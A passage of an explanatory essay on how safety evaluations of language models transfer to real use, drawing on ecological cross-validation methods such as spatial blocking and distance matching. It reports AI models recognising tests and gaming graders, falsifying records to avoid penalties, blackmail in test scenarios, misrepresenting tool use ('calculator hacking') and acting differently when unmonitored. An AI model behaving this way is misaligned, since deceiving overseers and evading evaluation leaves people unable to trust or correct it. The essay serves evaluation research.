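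Such reasoning seems much rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of its own staff's coding conversations and about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These samples came from different models, and ordinary requests rarely tempt a model to misbehave, so they don't show how a model would act if it faced the same temptation outside a test.

### When the simulation is real

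A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skills and tells it that the target computers are part of a simulation, but the model can also reach real ones. If the model gives too little weight to signs that a computer is real, it may break into a stranger's system.

As in the earlier network scan example, the correct response changes while the task looks much the same. But unlike the missing grass, the relevant variable is at least partly visible, because the model has some evidence that the computer is real.

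Experience with tests could make this mistake more likely. Suppose the model expects 999 of every 1,000 such tasks to be simulations, then finds evidence that is 100 times as likely in a real system as in a simulated one. The odds that the system is real are now 100 to 999, or about a 9% chance. The model would be right to think that it is probably in a simulation, but it should still stop, because a 9% chance of breaking into a stranger's computer is far too high.

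### A species doesn't respond to the test

Knapweed grows in the same places whether or not a botanist is counting it, so ecologists can test stationarity by collecting records in the new region. Records from some valleys are also evidence about the valleys they didn't survey. A language model, however, may behave differently in situations it classifies as tests. If it does, a good test result is stronger evidence about other situations it classifies as tests than about the rest.

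Højmark and colleagues used synthetic documents partly for this reason. In one of their examples, a model recognized that a conflict between a grader and users was a test, and decided to side with the users because it expected graders to reward that choice. Someone who looked only at its answer would have concluded that it wasn't reward-seeking.

Correcting a language model's behavior is also harder than correcting a niche model. Ecologists can refit a niche model once they have records from the invaded range, and refitting it doesn't change the plant. When developers catch a language model misbehaving in use, they may turn the case into a new test and train the model until it passes. OpenAI points out that this could select for models that misbehave only when they correctly detect that they are unmonitored.

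Training may also hide the problem without fixing it. In one test, o3 can avoid a penalty by falsifying records. Between the end of its skills training and its release, the share of attempts in which it wrote about scoring or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model now acted well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

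## Testing transfer before relying on it

A modeler can partly check in advance whether a model will work in a new setting by holding back some data and testing the model on it. The result depends heavily on which data the modeler holds back. Modelers usually hold back a random sample, which often makes the test too easy.

### Why random hold-outs flatter a model

Suppose a modeler has 500 records of a lizard from 20 islands and holds back 50 of them at random. Nearly every held-out record comes from an island that also has training records. The lizard may be absent from other islands only because it never reached them. But because each island has its own climate, a flexible model can learn to recognize the occupied islands by their temperature and rainfall. It will then predict the held-out records well but may fail on a new island. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) give a similar example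 in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, and point out that a model would use climate this way even if climate didn't matter to the species.

They found the same problem in real satellite tracking data from 43 female elk in Canada. A model of the elks' habitat choices looked outstanding when every elk contributed positions to both the training and the test data. On elk that were absent from training, the model did notably worse on average, and its scores varied much more.

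Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, collect examples of how much a model's score can depend on the test. For a world map of nematodes (tiny soil worms), R², roughly the share of the variation that a model explains, was 0.46 with random hold-outs and 0.19 with spatially separate ones. For forest biomass in central Africa, R² ranged from 0.14 to 0.53, depending on the test.

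### Blocks in space, environment and time

The simplest remedy is to hold out whole blocks. In spatial blocking, the modeler divides the map into large squares, trains a model on all but one, tests it on the square left out, and repeats this for each square. Alternatively, the modeler can hold out one record at a time and drop every training record within a set radius of it.

Roberts and colleagues compared these methods on 100 simulated landscapes, where they could measure the true error by applying each model to the other 99. Random hold-outs gave error estimates that were too low, while separating the data by blocks or by a radius gave estimates much closer to the true error. The model's errors resembled each other over a distance of about 10 grid cells. Blocks had to be substantially larger than that distance, but a radius equal to it was enough.

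A modeler can also test extrapolation by forming blocks in environmental space, for example by holding out the hottest fifth of the records. Spatial blocks can test extrapolation by accident, since holding out the northern third of a country may also remove the coldest places from training. Roberts and colleagues therefore recommend choosing blocks according to the model's intended use. Testing a model for new places with familiar climates requires spatially separate blocks that leave the full range of climates in training, while testing one for new climates also requires blocks in environmental space.

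Blocks can also be periods of time. In hindcasting, the modeler fits a model to present-day records, applies it to a reconstruction of a past climate, and compares the predicted range with fossils from that period. The fossil test of 24 tree species described earlier was a hindcast. Hindcasting is one of the few ways to test a forecast over thousands of years, but the results are hard to interpret. Species may have evolved since then or had different competitors at the time, so a model can fail on the past and still be right about the near future, or the reverse.

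Over shorter periods, the modeler can train on earlier years and test on later ones. *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for Species Distribution Modeling* (2025) used later records of a plant and a fish to check several ways of splitting the earlier data. Random splits overstated the AUC by up to 0.16.

### When blocks make the test too hard

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue that ecologists have overcorrected. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth, so they knew the correct value everywhere. They drew 500 training points, fitted a random forest, estimated its error in several ways, and repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns.

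When the training points were spread evenly or randomly over the area, random cross-validation estimated the error almost perfectly, but it underestimated the error when the points were clustered. The two spatial methods were too pessimistic. The one that dropped all training points within 350 km of the test point severely overestimated the error under every pattern, because it tested the model only far from its training data, while most of the map was close to some training point.

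Wadoux and colleagues recommend a probability sample instead. The researcher picks test locations at random from the whole area to be mapped, giving every location a known chance of selection, and measures the true value at each one. The resulting accuracy estimate is unbiased even when neighboring places resemble each other. This is clearly the best method when a researcher can visit the area. But nobody can collect test records from the climate of 2080, so for many transfers the modeler still has to choose how to split existing data.

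### Matching the test to the prediction area

Nearest-neighbor distance matching takes the objection into account by trying to make the test as hard as the intended use, measuring difficulty by distance to the nearest training point. The original version holds out one record at a time and removes just enough of its neighbors from the training data that these distances have the same distribution for held-out records as for locations in the prediction area.

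That version is slow because it fits a new model for every record. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, introduced a faster version with k folds. In one experiment with 4,000 training points, it cut the computing time from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes. It works as follows:

1. Measure the distance from each prediction location to its nearest training point.
2. Check whether the training points are clustered compared with the prediction locations. If they aren't, use random folds.
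3. If they are, group the training points into clusters and merge the clusters into k folds. Repeat this with many different numbers of clusters.
4. For each candidate set of folds, measure the distance from every held-out point to the nearest point in the other folds.
5. Keep the candidate whose held-out distances best match the distances from step 1.

The measure of mismatch is

W = ∫ |G_test(r) − G_use(r)| dr

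where G_test(r) is the share of held-out points within distance r of a training point, and G_use(r) is the same share for the prediction locations. In simulations, W explained at least 60% of the variation in how far the estimated accuracy was from the truth, so a modeler can use it as a warning that the test is a poor guide.

Meyer and colleagues show what difference the method makes for a map of plant species richness in South America. Their training plots are clustered, and much of the continent is far from any of them. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square error, in number of species) and R².

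| Model | Test | Error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 predictors | Random folds | 24.16 | 0.71 |
| 11 predictors | Distance-matched folds | 33.34 | 0.47 |
| 5 predictors | Random folds | 24.31 | 0.71 |
| 5 predictors | Distance-matched folds | 31.97 | 0.52 |

The random folds make the map look much better than it probably is. They also hide the simpler model's advantage, so a modeler who relied on them would have no reason to drop the six extra predictors. The size of that advantage is uncertain, though, because Meyer and colleagues chose the five predictors by their score on distance-matched folds.

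In 2026, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer reran the Amazon experiment with four sampling patterns, including one where all the training points lay outside the prediction area. They propose that modelers always adapt the test to the area where they will use the model, either by matching distances or by giving more weight to the test results that best resemble the intended use. Distance matching gave reliable estimates for three of the four patterns. When the prediction area was entirely new, every form of cross-validation overestimated the model's performance, because no split of the old data was as hard as the real task. The estimates became more accurate when the researchers limited them to the area of applicability.

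### Choosing folds for deployment contexts

The same procedure works for a language model if the developer can measure the distance between contexts. In an invented example, the only feature is the number of steps an agent completes on its own. The developer has six safety training scenarios, with 1, 2, 5, 6, 12 and 13 steps. Customers will use the agent for tasks of 3, 8, 9, 16, 18 and 20 steps. The distances from these tasks to the nearest training scenario are 1, 2, 3, 3, 5 and 7.

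The developer wants two folds whose held-out distances are similar to those in that list. If the two lists are the same length, W is the average absolute difference between entries in the same position after both lists are sorted.

| Folds | Held-out distances, sorted | W |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 12 and 2, 6, 13 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.5 |
| 1, 5, 6 and 2, 12, 13 | 1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 0.5 |
| 5, 6 and 1, 2, 12, 13 | 3, 3, 4, 4, 6, 7 | 1.0 |
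| 1, 2, 5, 6 and 12, 13 | 6, 6, 7, 7, 10, 11 | 4.3 |

The first split is too easy because every test scenario has a near-twin in training, as in the worst case of a random hold-out. The last is too hard, which is the problem Wadoux and colleagues raised. The second split matches best, so the developer would train one copy of the model on each fold and test it on the other.

The match has limits even here. Three of the customers' tasks are longer than anything in training, while some held-out scenarios at similar distances lie in the middle of the range. A customer might also want a 200-step task, which would have a distance of 187. No two training scenarios are more than 12 steps apart, so no choice of folds can imitate that task. The developer would need new test data or have to leave the task out of any claim.

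A real application would need more features. Training a large model once per fold would also be expensive, but a developer could use smaller models or a single well-chosen split.

### Keeping a safety evaluation held out

A safety evaluation measures transfer only if its scenarios are some distance from the training data. Suppose a developer adds thousands of scenarios resembling a blackmail test to the training data. The test is now almost no distance from its nearest training example, while most deployment contexts are as far away as before. The new score may be accurate for scenarios like the test, but the developer can no longer infer much from it about behavior in other contexts.

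Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, and Claude Opus 4.5, which had not, scored 0% on the honeypot tests. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from Sonnet's training data, a difference that these scores alone don't reveal.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on this kind of scenario. Anthropic now keeps the evaluation out of training because it regards blackmail as a symptom of a broader problem, and training on the symptom would make the problem harder to detect. Kutasov and colleagues still think it makes sense to train directly on narrow failures, such as one specific jailbreak, because the developer mainly wants to fix the failure and doesn't need the test as evidence about anything else.

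Keeping an evaluation's scenarios out of training doesn't fully protect it, because developers also use the evaluation to choose between training methods. Suppose a developer tries 20 datasets that all produce a true misalignment rate of 5% and tests each resulting model in 200 runs. The best model will typically score about 2% by luck alone. Ecologists face the same problem when they use cross-validation both to select a model and to report its accuracy, and the usual advice is to keep a separate test set for the final report. Kutasov and colleagues compared many datasets on the honeypot tests, so their broader automated assessment is an important second check. Ideally, a developer would also have another evaluation that nobody looks at until the training method is final.

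### Leaving out whole domains or interfaces

Random hold-outs are especially misleading for safety data that a language model has generated. If the model wrote 50 variations on each of 200 plots, a random tenth of the scenarios will share nearly all its plots with the training data. The developer should at least hold out every variation of some plots, as Roberts and colleagues held out all the data from some elk.

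Leaving larger blocks out of training makes the test harder. A developer can leave out a whole domain, as OpenAI did when it trained a model without health or science conversations and then tested it on health. A developer can also leave out a type of interface, for example by training a model on chat and email and then testing it as an agent that controls a web browser. Repeating this for each interface would show which ones the model can handle after training only on the others.

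The elk study suggests a way to decide how large the blocks should be. Roberts and colleagues also held out groups of elk whose home ranges didn't overlap with those of the training elk, and the score fell no further, which suggests that individual elk were already independent enough. A developer could hold out plots, then domains, then interfaces, and note where the score stops falling. If it falls at every level, the developer should expect another drop in the next unfamiliar setting.

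OpenAI's experiment with good and bad documents about AI shows why testing at a single level isn't enough. The method would have looked like a success if OpenAI had tested the models only on multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on, and not also in chat and as agents.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers whose models are already in use can draw test cases from the deployment distribution itself, which most ecologists cannot do. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying information, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about tool use. OpenAI uses the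 share of bad replies as its forecast for the new model and can check that forecast after release.

They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They made the forecasts for two of the releases afterward, much like hindcasts. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

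*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) compared forecasts from replayed conversations with forecasts from OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of difficult prompts that caused trouble in the past and cover only some kinds of misbehavior. When a rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, the figure for the replayed conversations was 84%. Their median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

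For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall as replaying conversations. Replaying conversations gave the better forecast for eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

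The simulation is hardest for agents, because a model that is still being tested shouldn't be able to change real files or send real messages. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. After they gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood then, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

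Realistic conversations also make a model less likely to recognize a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations, 5.4% of the real ones, and nearly all of the traditional evaluations as tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) examines how easily models can distinguish test scenarios from logs of real coding-agent sessions by the UK AI Security Institute's staff.

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's traffic, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would behave better. Old public data are worth using, but they produce clearly less accurate forecasts than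 recent private data.

### Uses that don't exist yet

Replaying conversations comes close to the probability sample that Wadoux and colleagues recommend. But a probability sample must give every case in the target population some chance of selection, and the replayed conversations come from people who were using the previous model. If the new model is the first version of ChatGPT that can control a browser, requests to do so have no chance of being in the sample. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

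The ChatGPT sample also left out some existing uses, including business accounts, software that calls the model directly, and conversations with attached files. It covered only one reply per conversation, so it could miss problems that build up over several replies.

The method is also weak at detecting rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. If a developer sees no failures in n independent conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For a million conversations, that upper limit is about 300 failures per 100 million. Developers still need tests that provoke rare and serious failures, even though such tests can't measure how often those failures will occur.

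### What a report of transfer should state

A customer can't tell from a single misalignment rate whether it applies to their own use. Meyer and Pebesma recommend that ecologists publish the area of applicability alongside their predictions, and a safety report could similarly include the range of uses its misalignment rate applies to.

A report on transfer should first describe the range that the training data covered, including combinations of features, and state which tests the developer used to choose the training method. It should then describe how far the intended uses lie from that range and how the developer measured this. Third, it should give the error at each level of novelty. Meyer and colleagues' software estimates this for niche models by repeating cross-validation with folds of very different sizes, which produces test points at many distances from the training data. It then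 fits a curve of error against dissimilarity.

Here is an invented example for an agent whose safety training covered tasks of up to 20 steps and included tool use and harmful requests, but never both in the same task.

| Novelty of the use | Share of expected use | Failures in testing | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 70% | 4 in 2,000 runs | 0.2% |
| Novel combination: harmful requests with tools | 25% | 18 in 600 runs | 3% |
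| Strict extrapolation: 21 to 60 steps | 4% | 12 in 150 runs | 8% |
| Over 60 steps, or tools added after testing | 1% | Not tested | No claim |

The average failure rate across the tested grades, weighted by expected use, is about 1.2%. A customer whose tasks all take 40 steps should expect a rate closer to 8%. That estimate is based on only 150 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 13%.

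The last row, for uses with no claim, matters most when a product changes. If the developer later lets the agent make payments, that use belongs there until someone has tested it, however good the other rates are.
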